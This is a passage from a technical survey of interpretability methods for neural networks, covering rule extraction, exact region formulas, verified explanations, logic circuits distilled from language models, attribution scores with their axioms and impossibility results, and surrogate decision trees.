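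To see how much this shortcut reduces accuracy, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared it with CORELS, a program that searches for optimal rules. On the first layer of a small network that rates cars, CORELS reached 93.4% accuracy and the M-of-N search reached 90.3% at similar complexity. On the second layer, the figures were 99.05% and 98.4%. CORELS ran out of memory on a network with a single layer of 25 hidden neurons.

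The main experiment used three networks for recognising handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, a dense layer of 128 neurons and an output layer. One network used ReLUs in its convolutional layers and another used tanh, a smoother function. The third network's hidden layers learned to reconstruct images, and only its output layer learned to classify them. The researchers gave each layer's rules the network's true activations as inputs, so errors could not build up from one layer to the next.

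In the ReLU and tanh networks, the dense hidden layer was the hardest to describe. Even the most complex rules left a larger error there than in the other layers. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that the layer has many inputs that matter too little individually to be included in a rule but have a large effect together. An M-of-N rule has trouble with this because it counts every input equally. In the convolutional layers, the rules for the tanh network were much simpler than those for the ReLU network, with about the same error. In the third network, the hidden layers were generally easier to describe, but no rule, however complex, described the output layer accurately.

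Output layers trained in the usual way gave the best results. The researchers repeated the test on networks for clothing and faces:

| Images | Accuracy, no penalty | Complexity | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Clothing | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |
| Faces | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |

On the scale for the digit network, a 3-of-9 rule scores about 0.06. A rule that scores 0.7 has roughly 10²⁷ terms when written with "and" and "or," but takes one line in M-of-N form. The measure therefore makes some rules look far less readable than they are.

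The accuracies are also less impressive than they seem. If each rule separates one digit from the other nine, a rule that never fires would be right about 90% of the time. On the face data, which has 40 people, it would be right about 97.5% of the time.

The gap between the rules and the network was larger on adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to mislead a network. Odense and d'Avila Garcez made 1,000 of these images, and the digit network misclassified all of them. When rules replaced its output layer, the network classified 376 correctly. The researchers suggest that the rules may make the network more robust. However, the rules failed to explain the original output layer on at least those 376 images, because they gave a different answer.

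### An exact formula for each region

Rules based only on whether neurons are on or off lose accuracy partly because they ignore how strongly each neuron fires. The linear formula for a region keeps that information. Chu, Hu and colleagues turned these formulas into an explanation method called OpenBox in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018). For each class, the formula has one coefficient per input, which a person can read like the weights of an ordinary linear model.

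Kolárik and colleagues give a network small enough to work through by hand. It has three inputs between 0 and 4, two hidden ReLU neurons and two classes:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

score for class 1 = h₁ − 4h₂, score for class 2 = −h₁ + 4h₂.

For the input (1, 1, 3), the first hidden neuron is on with a value of 5, and the second is off because its total is −3. Removing the second neuron leaves a score of 2x₁ + x₃ for class 1 and the negative of that for class 2. The network chooses class 1 for this input and for every other input with the same activation pattern.

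x₂ can still affect the answer even though it isn't in the formula, because the formula holds only while the second neuron is off, which requires x₂ to be no greater than x₁ + x₃. For example, the input (1, 1, 1) has the same activation pattern, but raising its x₂ to 4 switches the second neuron on and changes the answer to class 2. Chu and colleagues therefore include the region's boundaries in the explanation. They proved that each region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, defined by inequalities that come from the on-off states of the hidden neurons. OpenBox discards the inequalities that don't form part of the boundary.

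The method goes through the training data and stores a formula whenever it finds a new pattern, so it doesn't need to list every region in advance. In networks with ten hidden neurons, trained on pairs of clothing types, Chu and colleagues found 78 patterns for boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers, out of 1,024 possible patterns. For about half of the test images, the most similar other image had exactly the same explanation. LIME, a popular method that fits a separate simple model around each input, gave less consistent explanations on the same images.

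The formulas were exact, but the coefficients for coats and pullovers formed a cluttered picture that Chu and colleagues thought could be hard to understand. They then trained a second network with constraints that kept its weights non-negative and mostly small. This change to the network, rather than a better explanation method, produced clearer coefficients that highlighted the collar of the coats and the shoulders of the pullovers. The second network's test accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 86.8% for the first.

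Larger networks would also divide the same data among many more regions. If almost every input falls into its own region, the list of formulas is almost as long as the list of inputs. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposes interpreting groups of neighbouring regions, or polytopes, instead, partly because a direction in a network's activations can have several meanings. The paper predicts that such a direction passes through several groups of polytopes, each with one meaning. It also predicts that polytope boundaries lie closer together where meanings change, and that polytopes mark out where a direction keeps its usual meaning.

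To test the first prediction, the researchers clustered activation vectors from an image classifier and from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and found clusters with recognisable meanings. This is fairly weak support, because nearby vectors could share a meaning even if polytopes were the wrong unit of description. A further difficulty is that language models rescale their activations before each layer, which preserves a vector's direction but can move it into a different polytope. This seems to favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes, but a description in terms of directions alone still has to account for neurons switching on and off, which polytopes record.

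### Conditions that guarantee an answer

A formula for a region usually involves every input, but people often want to know something narrower, such as which facts in an application were enough to settle the decision. An abductive explanation gives a set of inputs that, if held at their current values, guarantee the network's decision whatever the other inputs are. It is minimal if no input can be removed from the set without losing the guarantee. A minimal explanation is like a neuron's minimal sufficient condition, except that it applies to the whole network and to one particular case.

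A simple deletion algorithm finds such a set:

1. Start with every input held at its current value.
2. Release one input and ask a verifier whether any values of the released inputs would change the answer.
3. If none would, leave the input free. Otherwise, hold it again.
4. Repeat for each remaining input.

The verifier is a program that either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. The three-input network above outputs class 1 exactly when 4x₂ ≤ 6x₁ + 5x₃, so a person can do the verifier's work by hand. For the input (1, 1, 3), the result depends on which input the algorithm tries to release first.

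| First input released | Explanation that remains | Check |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3 | 4 ≤ 15, even if x₁ = 0 |
| x₂ | x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 | 16 ≤ 21, even if x₂ = 4 |
| x₃ | x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | 4 ≤ 6, even if x₃ = 0 |

All three explanations are true and minimal, but no input appears in all of them. An applicant who received only the first might wrongly conclude that x₁ played no part in the decision, because each explanation lists inputs that were sufficient for the decision and can omit others that mattered.

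*VeriX* (2022) applies this approach to image classifiers. In the settings that Kolárik and colleagues describe, the released inputs can vary by up to a chosen share of their range, such as 0.5%, 5% or 100%. At 5%, the guarantee does not cover larger changes. The program can try inputs in order of the network's sensitivity to them, which tends to release more of them, or in random order, which is faster. It needs a separate query for each input, so a colour image with 3,072 values needs thousands of proofs. How hard each proof can be depends on the network.

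The form of an explanation also limits how much of the input space it can cover. Holding x₁ at 1 and x₃ at 3 covers only a line in that space. The condition x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ guarantees the same answer on five sixths of the space, but no list of fixed inputs can express it, because the condition relates the inputs to one another.

Kolárik and colleagues look for conditions of this more general kind. Their method uses a logical solver to prove that the given input can't belong to another class. Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a broader condition that still guarantees the class. To speed up the proof, the method can fix hidden neurons in the on or off state they have for that input, so the solver doesn't have to consider both. The fixed states then become part of the explanation. In the three-input network, fixing both neurons gives 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃, which is the same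 region that OpenBox would give.

Fixing every neuron's state can be too restrictive. A hybrid version makes a small change to the input that alters the network's answer, identifies which neurons switch on or off as a result, and leaves only those neurons free. Another version fixes nothing and only gives the solver a hint about which state to try first.

The researchers tested networks with 50 neurons per layer, using up to 14 hidden layers for images and up to 8 for medical data. They explained 100 inputs from each dataset, with a limit of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. An earlier encoding without these aids never finished on networks with more than four layers. The hybrid version was usually the fastest or second fastest, while fixing every neuron led to timeouts on some deep image networks. VeriX was much slower on images but slightly faster on networks that predict heart-attack risk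 from 13 features. With 200 neurons per layer, only some of the methods finished on networks of every depth.

Fixing neurons often widened the explanations, although it might be expected to narrow them. In networks trained on heart-attack data, with one to four layers, every explanation from the version that fixed every neuron contained the corresponding explanation from the version that only guided the solver. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that fixing neurons simplifies the problem, which makes it easier for the solver to generalise.

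Each of these explanations can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX. If an explanation fixes every neuron in a network with 14 layers of 50 neurons, writing the neurons' conditions in terms of 3,072 inputs takes about 2.15 million coefficients. As plain text, 100 megabytes would fill about 50,000 pages. Kolárik and colleagues argue that this doesn't prevent interpretation, because other programs can turn the formulas into pictures within seconds. One of their pictures shows how far the pixels of a digit can darken without changing the network's answer. A person can read that picture, but it shows only one point in the set that the formula describes, and only a machine can check the formula that contains the full guarantee.

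### Converting language models into logic circuits

Even the largest network in those tests had far fewer neurons than a language model such as GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 in a single MLP layer. In a preliminary paper, *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) converted two language models completely into logic by giving up exactness. The models were DistilGPT2, which has six blocks of attention and MLP layers, and BERT, which has twelve. The researchers had trained both to sort tweets into four emotions.

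The circuit gives each word or word fragment one of a limited number of states. In each block, simple logic selects which other fragments to consider, and if-then rules use that selection to assign the next state. After the last block, each condition that holds adds a whole-number vote for or against each emotion. One version of the circuit selects fragments by comparing whole-number scores, while the other uses learned rules, so every step before its final vote is a rule.

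The tables behind these rules would be far too long if they covered every combination of conditions, so Li and colleagues record only the combinations that occur in the training data. The program can fill in the remaining rows, which engineers call "don't-cares," with whatever values make the rules shortest.

The neuron with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1 shows how much this can shorten the rules. Suppose B and C always switch together in the data, and are never on unless A or D is on too. Only seven of the 16 patterns then occur, and the neuron fires on exactly the three in which B is on. The single rule "B is on" can then replace the three original rules with no errors on the data. But it is wrong on five of the nine patterns that never occurred, which matters if new inputs include those patterns.

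Li and colleagues replace the blocks one at a time, starting from the output. This tells them which distinctions the later blocks use, so earlier blocks can drop the others. After each replacement, they retrain the remaining blocks to work with the circuit. They compared the finished circuits with a simple model that only counts word fragments. The results are averages over three runs for the circuits:

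| Model | DistilGPT2: correct | DistilGPT2: same answer as original | BERT: correct | BERT: same answer as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | n/a | 77.8% | n/a |
| Circuit that compares scores | 66.5% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| Circuit with learned selection rules | 57.4% | 59.7% | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| Counts of word fragments | 64.0% | 65.3% | 64.0% | 65.0% |

The circuits that compare scores outperform word counts, which ignore the order and relations of words, by 2.5 points for DistilGPT2 and 6 for BERT. For DistilGPT2, the most fully rule-based version does worse than word counts. Li and colleagues also exported the circuits as hardware designs that match them bit for bit, but this does not show that the circuits match the original network.

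A person can trace individual decisions through the circuit. For a tweet about being exhausted and ready to cry, followed by a crying emoji, the DistilGPT2 circuit outputs "sadness." Of the 73 conditions that hold for this tweet, the three strongest concern which fragments the last block selects, and one of them leads back through a rule to the emoji and the word "cry." Those three supply about a quarter of the margin over "joy," and most of the rest comes from many smaller votes. Tracing one decision is much easier than understanding the whole circuit, which contains 240,439 elementary conditions and a large table that assigns the first states.

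It is less clear that the circuit explains DistilGPT2. Li and colleagues fitted it only to the 3,032 of 3,257 training tweets that the original network classified correctly. They argue that a small circuit would otherwise waste capacity on copying errors that do not carry over to new tweets. But because the network's final answers on those tweets are all correct, they cannot distinguish it from any other model that classifies the tweets correctly. The network's internal activations do provide some information about it, but the retraining after each replacement alters these too.

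Restricting the training tweets did not make the circuits agree less with the original network on new tweets from the same task. When Li and colleagues used all the training tweets, with the network's own answers as labels, agreement fell slightly for both versions of both models. For the DistilGPT2 circuit that compares scores, it fell from 69.2% to 67.9%. This comparison used one run, and the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. On tweets from other tasks, the score-comparing circuits agreed slightly more with the original when trained on all the tweets.

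Overall agreement can also hide a change in behaviour. With one to three blocks replaced, the hybrid of circuit and network was slightly more accurate than the original DistilGPT2, at 75.2% to 75.7%, although its agreement with the original had already fallen to between 82% and 91%.

The published averages also limit how many of DistilGPT2's errors the finished circuit can reproduce. Let s be the share of test tweets on which both give the same wrong answer. They agree on 69.5% of tweets, so both are right on 69.5% − s. The circuit is right on 66.5%, so it must be right where DistilGPT2 is wrong on s − 3%. DistilGPT2 is wrong in both the s and the s − 3% groups, so their sum can't exceed its error rate of 25.3%, and s is at most about 14.2%. The circuit therefore gives a different answer on at least 44% of the tweets that DistilGPT2 gets wrong, and its rules cannot explain those errors.

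## Attributing an output to inputs and internal parts

Attribution methods assign a score to each input or internal part of a network for how much it mattered to an output. Someone who wants to know why a network rejected an applicant may only need to see which facts mattered and how much, rather than a rule or a formula. Scoring the inputs of a network with 1,000 inputs gives 1,000 scores, however many linear regions the network has.

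Zhang and colleagues rank attribution below logical rules in explanatory power, because readers have to turn the scores into an explanation themselves. A harder problem is that an input or internal part can "matter" to an output in several senses. Each method uses a formula for one of these senses, so different methods can give different scores for the same output.

### Formulas for scoring the inputs

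The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes when input xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. A forward pass and a backward pass give the gradient for all inputs at once. The forward pass calculates the output, and the backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back to the inputs. When the lending neuron fires, its gradient equals its weights, so an applicant with income, savings and no missed payment gets scores of 2, 1 and −2. The third score is −2 even though this applicant never missed a payment, because a missed payment would have lowered the output.

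Multiplying each gradient by its input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, changes the scores to 2, 1 and 0. They add up to 3 rather than the neuron's output of 2.5 because they leave out the bias of −0.5.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron j has a relevance Rⱼ, which LRP splits among the neurons feeding into j according to how much each contributed to its total zⱼ:

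Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the earlier layer, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j. LRP's conservation rule requires the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer, so Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ. The formula satisfies this exactly only in a network without biases, because otherwise some of the relevance goes to the biases instead of the inputs. In a ReLU network, the formula gives the same scores as gradient times input. An active neuron's activation equals its total, so the totals cancel and leave only the weights along the active paths. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists variants that behave differently, such as an ε-rule that reduces noise and a γ-rule that favours positive contributions.

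Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which compares the input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of information, such as a black image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

A program moves from the baseline to the input in small equal steps along a straight line, averages each input's gradient over those steps, and multiplies that average by the distance the input moved. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. With a baseline of all zeros, the lending neuron is off for the first sixth of the path, so the applicant's scores are five sixths of the earlier ones, or 1.67, 0.83 and 0, which add up to 2.5.

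Shapley values come from the economics of dividing a shared cost or gain. Starting from the baseline, a program switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time and credits each with the change it causes. The Shapley value of an input is its average credit over all n! orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders [f(inputs up to and including i) − f(inputs before i)]

For the same applicant, income adds 1.5 to the output if it comes before savings and 2 if it comes after, so its score is the average, 1.75. Savings gets 0.75. An exact calculation for n inputs needs the network's output for all 2ⁿ combinations of actual and baseline values. Programs such as SHAP estimate the scores from a sample of these combinations, but adding the pixels of a 100 by 100 image in even one order takes about 10,000 runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that mixtures of the input and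 the baseline could be so unlike the training data that they distort the scores.

### Two inputs that can replace each other

The methods disagree most clearly when one input makes another unnecessary. Consider a network with one hidden neuron that computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂).

The network's output is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so either input alone is enough to make the output 1. At (1, 1) the hidden neuron is off, and small changes to the inputs don't switch it on, so both gradients are 0. Setting just one input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a score based on removing inputs one at a time is also 0 for both.

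Integrated gradients moves along the path (α, α) from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient with respect to each input is 1 while α is below ½ and 0 afterwards, so each input gets 0.5. For Shapley values, whichever input comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each again gets 0.5.

The table also includes the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 at (1, 1) but 0 if either input is 0.

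| Score | Lending neuron: income, savings, missed payment | Either input is enough | Both inputs are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 1, −2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient × input, basic LRP | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Drop in output when one input is set to 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.67, 0.83, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 1.75, 0.75, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

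These scores are all correct, but they measure different things. The gradient gives the effect of a small change. Removing an input shows whether the output depends on it while the others keep their values. Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together from the baseline and divides the total change in output among them. Shapley values give each input's average effect when the inputs are added one at a time in random order. An applicant who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help needs the gradient. Someone dividing responsibility for a decision among several facts needs integrated gradients or Shapley values.

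None of these scores is enough on its own to show how a function combines its inputs. Integrated gradients and Shapley values cannot distinguish "either is enough" from "both are needed." Removing one input at a time can, but when either input is enough, both score zero, just as they would if the function ignored them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses.

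The scores can still expose errors. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that screens molecules for drug research, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours. This led them to discover that the network's architecture failed to combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### What the axioms guarantee

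Checking scores against a correct answer is difficult because nobody knows in advance how much each input should get. Sundararajan and colleagues instead listed properties, or axioms, that reasonable scores should have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one place and give different outputs, the input that differs gets a nonzero score.
- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
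- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Dummy: an input that never affects the output gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their separate scores.
- Symmetry: inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy all six. The gradient and gradient times input satisfy the last four but fail sensitivity wherever the function has flattened out, as at (1, 1) above. Gradient times input is complete for ReLU networks with no biases when the baseline is zero, but the gradient alone generally isn't. Basic LRP has the same properties as gradient times input in a ReLU network.

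Other propagation rules can violate implementation invariance. DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, passes back differences from a baseline. These two networks always give the same output:

max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

Two networks differ only in where they subtract 1. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for one network and 2 and −1 for the other. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the version of LRP they tested also gave different scores for the two networks.

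More than one method satisfies the axioms. Integrated gradients is the only method based on a single path that always satisfies symmetry, but Shapley values, which average over many paths, satisfy the same axioms. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is always the smaller input along the path, while Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

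Implementation invariance requires attribution scores to ignore how a network implements its function, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains. Two networks that reach the same outputs by different procedures therefore get identical scores, so the scores can't show which procedure a network uses. Finding that out requires looking at its internal parts.

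### Scoring internal parts

Activation patching measures what happens to the output when one internal part behaves as if the network had received a different input. For example, GPT-2 Small should complete "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary." A second prompt swaps the two names, so that "John" is correct. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record a measure L of its answer, such as how much it prefers "Mary" to "John."
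2. Run it on the second prompt, called the patch prompt, and save the activation of every part.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace one part's activation with the saved one, and record the change in L.
4. Repeat the third step for every other part, then average the results over many pairs of prompts.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP, so testing all 156 parts takes 158 forward passes for each pair of prompts. Testing all 36,864 MLP neurons separately takes 36,866 passes.

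Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. If a is a part's activation in the original run and a′ is its activation in the patch run, the estimated change in L is

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a,

with the gradient taken from the original run. This is the first term of a Taylor series, which treats L as a straight line near a. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every part. The estimate can be wrong if the line bends before a′. In the "either is enough" function, changing x₁ from 0 to 3 while x₂ stays at 0 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at (0, 0) predicts a rise of 3.

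The direction of patching also matters, even when every measurement is exact. If we start from (1, 1) and replace one input with its value from (0, 0), the output doesn't change, so both inputs seem irrelevant. If we start from (0, 0) and replace one input with its value from (1, 1), the output changes from 0 to 1, so each input seems fully responsible.

Automated circuit search looks for the parts and connections that suffice for a behaviour. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works backward from the output and tests one connection at a time by patching it. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection for the rest of the search. Edge attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection and keeps those with the largest estimates.

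| Method | What it scores | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input, LRP | All inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | All inputs | Usually 20–300 | Usually 20–300 |
| Exact Shapley values | All n inputs | 2ⁿ | 0 |
| Activation patching | 156 heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small | 158 | 0 |
| ACDC | 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small | Up to about 32,500 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, edge attribution patching | All parts or connections | 2 | 1 |

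The count of connections treats each attention head as having three separate inputs. The compute listed in the last three rows is for one pair of prompts.

Methods that search for circuits can miss backup parts. In the "either is enough" function at (1, 1), with a patch input of (0, 0), suppressing x₁ alone has no effect, so ACDC removes x₁ if it tests that input first. Removing x₂ as well would change the output to 0, so ACDC keeps x₂. Testing them in the opposite order would leave only x₁. Either circuit is enough to produce the output, but neither shows that the network has a backup. Edge attribution patching gives both inputs a score of 0, and if it removes both, the remaining circuit gives the wrong output.

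### Relevance propagation in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, contain operations for which the basic LRP formula does not conserve relevance. For example, when a network multiplies two activations x and y, gradient times input assigns xy to each, so the scores add up to twice the product. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues collect rules for such cases. For multiplications, they halve both scores. For the smooth functions that replace ReLUs, they treat the output as the input times a constant. They also treat attention weights and the rescaling factor in normalisation layers as constants.

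These rules make the backward pass more stable but leave out some effects. For example, when attention weights are held constant, a word gets credit for the information that attention moves from it, but not for influencing where the model attends.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues propose relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from these rules. It still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. They tested it on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary, using eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with full activation patching, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

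In another test, on subject–verb agreement in the smallest model, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation. The correlation of 0.956 comes from one artificial task and measures agreement with activation patching. Even if RelP agreed perfectly with activation patching, it could still miss the backup parts that activation patching misses.

### Tests with randomised weights

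An attribution method that gives the same scores whatever a network has learned cannot explain what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several methods for this failure on image classifiers, where the scores form a picture called a saliency map. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, from the output to the input. In another, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A useful map should change in both cases.

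The gradient and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarser map, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed. Its maps hardly changed even after all the weights were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a network.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised many layers, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the scores stayed high. When they included the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

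Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had already raised this point in response to a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten-digit image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all of them a score of zero for any network, which inflates the correlation between scores from the trained and randomised networks. When Sundararajan and Taly left these pixels out, the correlation between absolute scores fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the image by random numbers gave a similar correlation, 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image itself. They did not claim to have shown that attribution methods are trustworthy.

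Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's patterns into the map. A person looking only at the brightness of a map may therefore mistake the image's structure for something the network learned, even if the scores are sensitive to the weights. They found that the conclusions for images did not transfer directly to text.

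In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) defended guided backpropagation by questioning the images used in the original test. If the only object in an image is a digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a correct map would highlight it for both. They designed tasks in which the answer depended on only one of several objects, such as a digit beside a rectangle or circle. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one. This shows that the method can respond to learned weights, although the evidence consists mainly of example maps. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the original test but conclude that the test may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods.

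In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that ranking methods by how much their maps change as layers are randomised can reward bad explanations. Random noise gets an almost perfect score because no map resembles the previous one. Randomising only the top layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers pass on no information about part of an image, the top layers cannot respond to it, so a faithful map should still leave that part blank. In a separate test, they blurred the highest-scoring image regions and measured the effect on the network's prediction. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified influential regions better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

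Given these replies, the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. It can still reject a method that produces the same map for every network on every task, but that is a narrower failure than the one Adebayo and colleagues attributed to guided backpropagation.

### What complete scores cannot guarantee

A method can respond to the network's weights and still mislead someone about what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a function is a sum of one-input functions, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

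Functions with a single input show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare

f(x) = x with g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x.

Both f and g equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But near x = 1, f is rising and g is falling. Someone who wants a higher output should increase x for f and reduce it for g, and the score doesn't show which to do.

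The theorem extends this to functions with many inputs under two assumptions. There must be room to vary the input around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition if the behaviour near the input is itself piecewise linear. Then, for any test that uses only the scores to decide between two local behaviours,

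specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Specificity is the test's lowest chance of being right across all models with one behaviour, and sensitivity is its lowest chance across all models with the other. No test based on these scores has a better worst-case guarantee than tossing a coin, for which specificity and sensitivity sum to 1. The theorem does not apply to the gradient, which is not complete and reliably shows whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes.

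A worst case could be rare among networks that people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and chose 20 test examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the result. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, its averaged version SmoothGrad, and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The researchers scored single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions of a map, so the image result counts less against the methods as they are normally used.

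Integrated gradients divides the difference from a baseline among the inputs, and the theorem does not show that this division is wrong. A defender can reply that the method was never meant to predict small changes. But people do use such scores to make predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion does not follow from the scores alone.

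Their alternative is to change the inputs and rerun the network. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and an auditor wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five randomly chosen tests would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, without false alarms. Checking ten features together with a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

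Correlated inputs cause a different problem for ranking features. Suppose a lender records income from both payslips and tax returns. One training run may produce a network that relies on the payslips, while another may produce an equally accurate network that relies on the tax returns. If a single ranking for both networks puts one source above the other, it must be wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this argument as a theorem and gives a machine-checked proof. The theorem limits general claims about which features matter, but a ranking for one particular network can still be correct.

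*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each input cannot represent some very simple functions of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. A score of 1 for x₁ and x₂ together would avoid dividing the credit in the "either is enough" function. But n inputs can form 2ⁿ groups, so a method must also choose which to score. *Sum-of-Parts* trains a network to learn its own groups, which makes that network easier to explain but does not explain a dense network that has already been trained.

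## Approximating the network with a simpler model

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates a network, and people may be able to read it even when they cannot read the network. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish global surrogates, which imitate the whole network, from local ones, which imitate it near a single input. Fitting either kind requires only the ability to run the network. Dao and Lee (2020), in *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, point out that people who use a network through a programming interface have no other option, because they cannot see its weights.

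This approach gives up on describing the network's internal computation. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) recommend no longer trying to understand networks neuron by neuron, because the effect of one hidden neuron depends on all the others in its layer. They prefer to train a decision tree that imitates the network's answers "but works in a completely different way."

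### Growing a tree by querying the network

Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of data because every question divides the examples. Starting from 435 examples, five even splits leave about 14 in each branch, which is too few to choose the next question reliably. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this problem with TREPAN, an algorithm that invents as many new examples as it needs and uses the network to label them:

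1. Run the network on the training examples and replace their labels with its answers.
2. Start with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
3. Pick the leaf n with the highest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)). Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity here covers only those inputs.
4. Invent inputs that meet all the conditions on the path to that leaf, until there are at least 1,000 examples.
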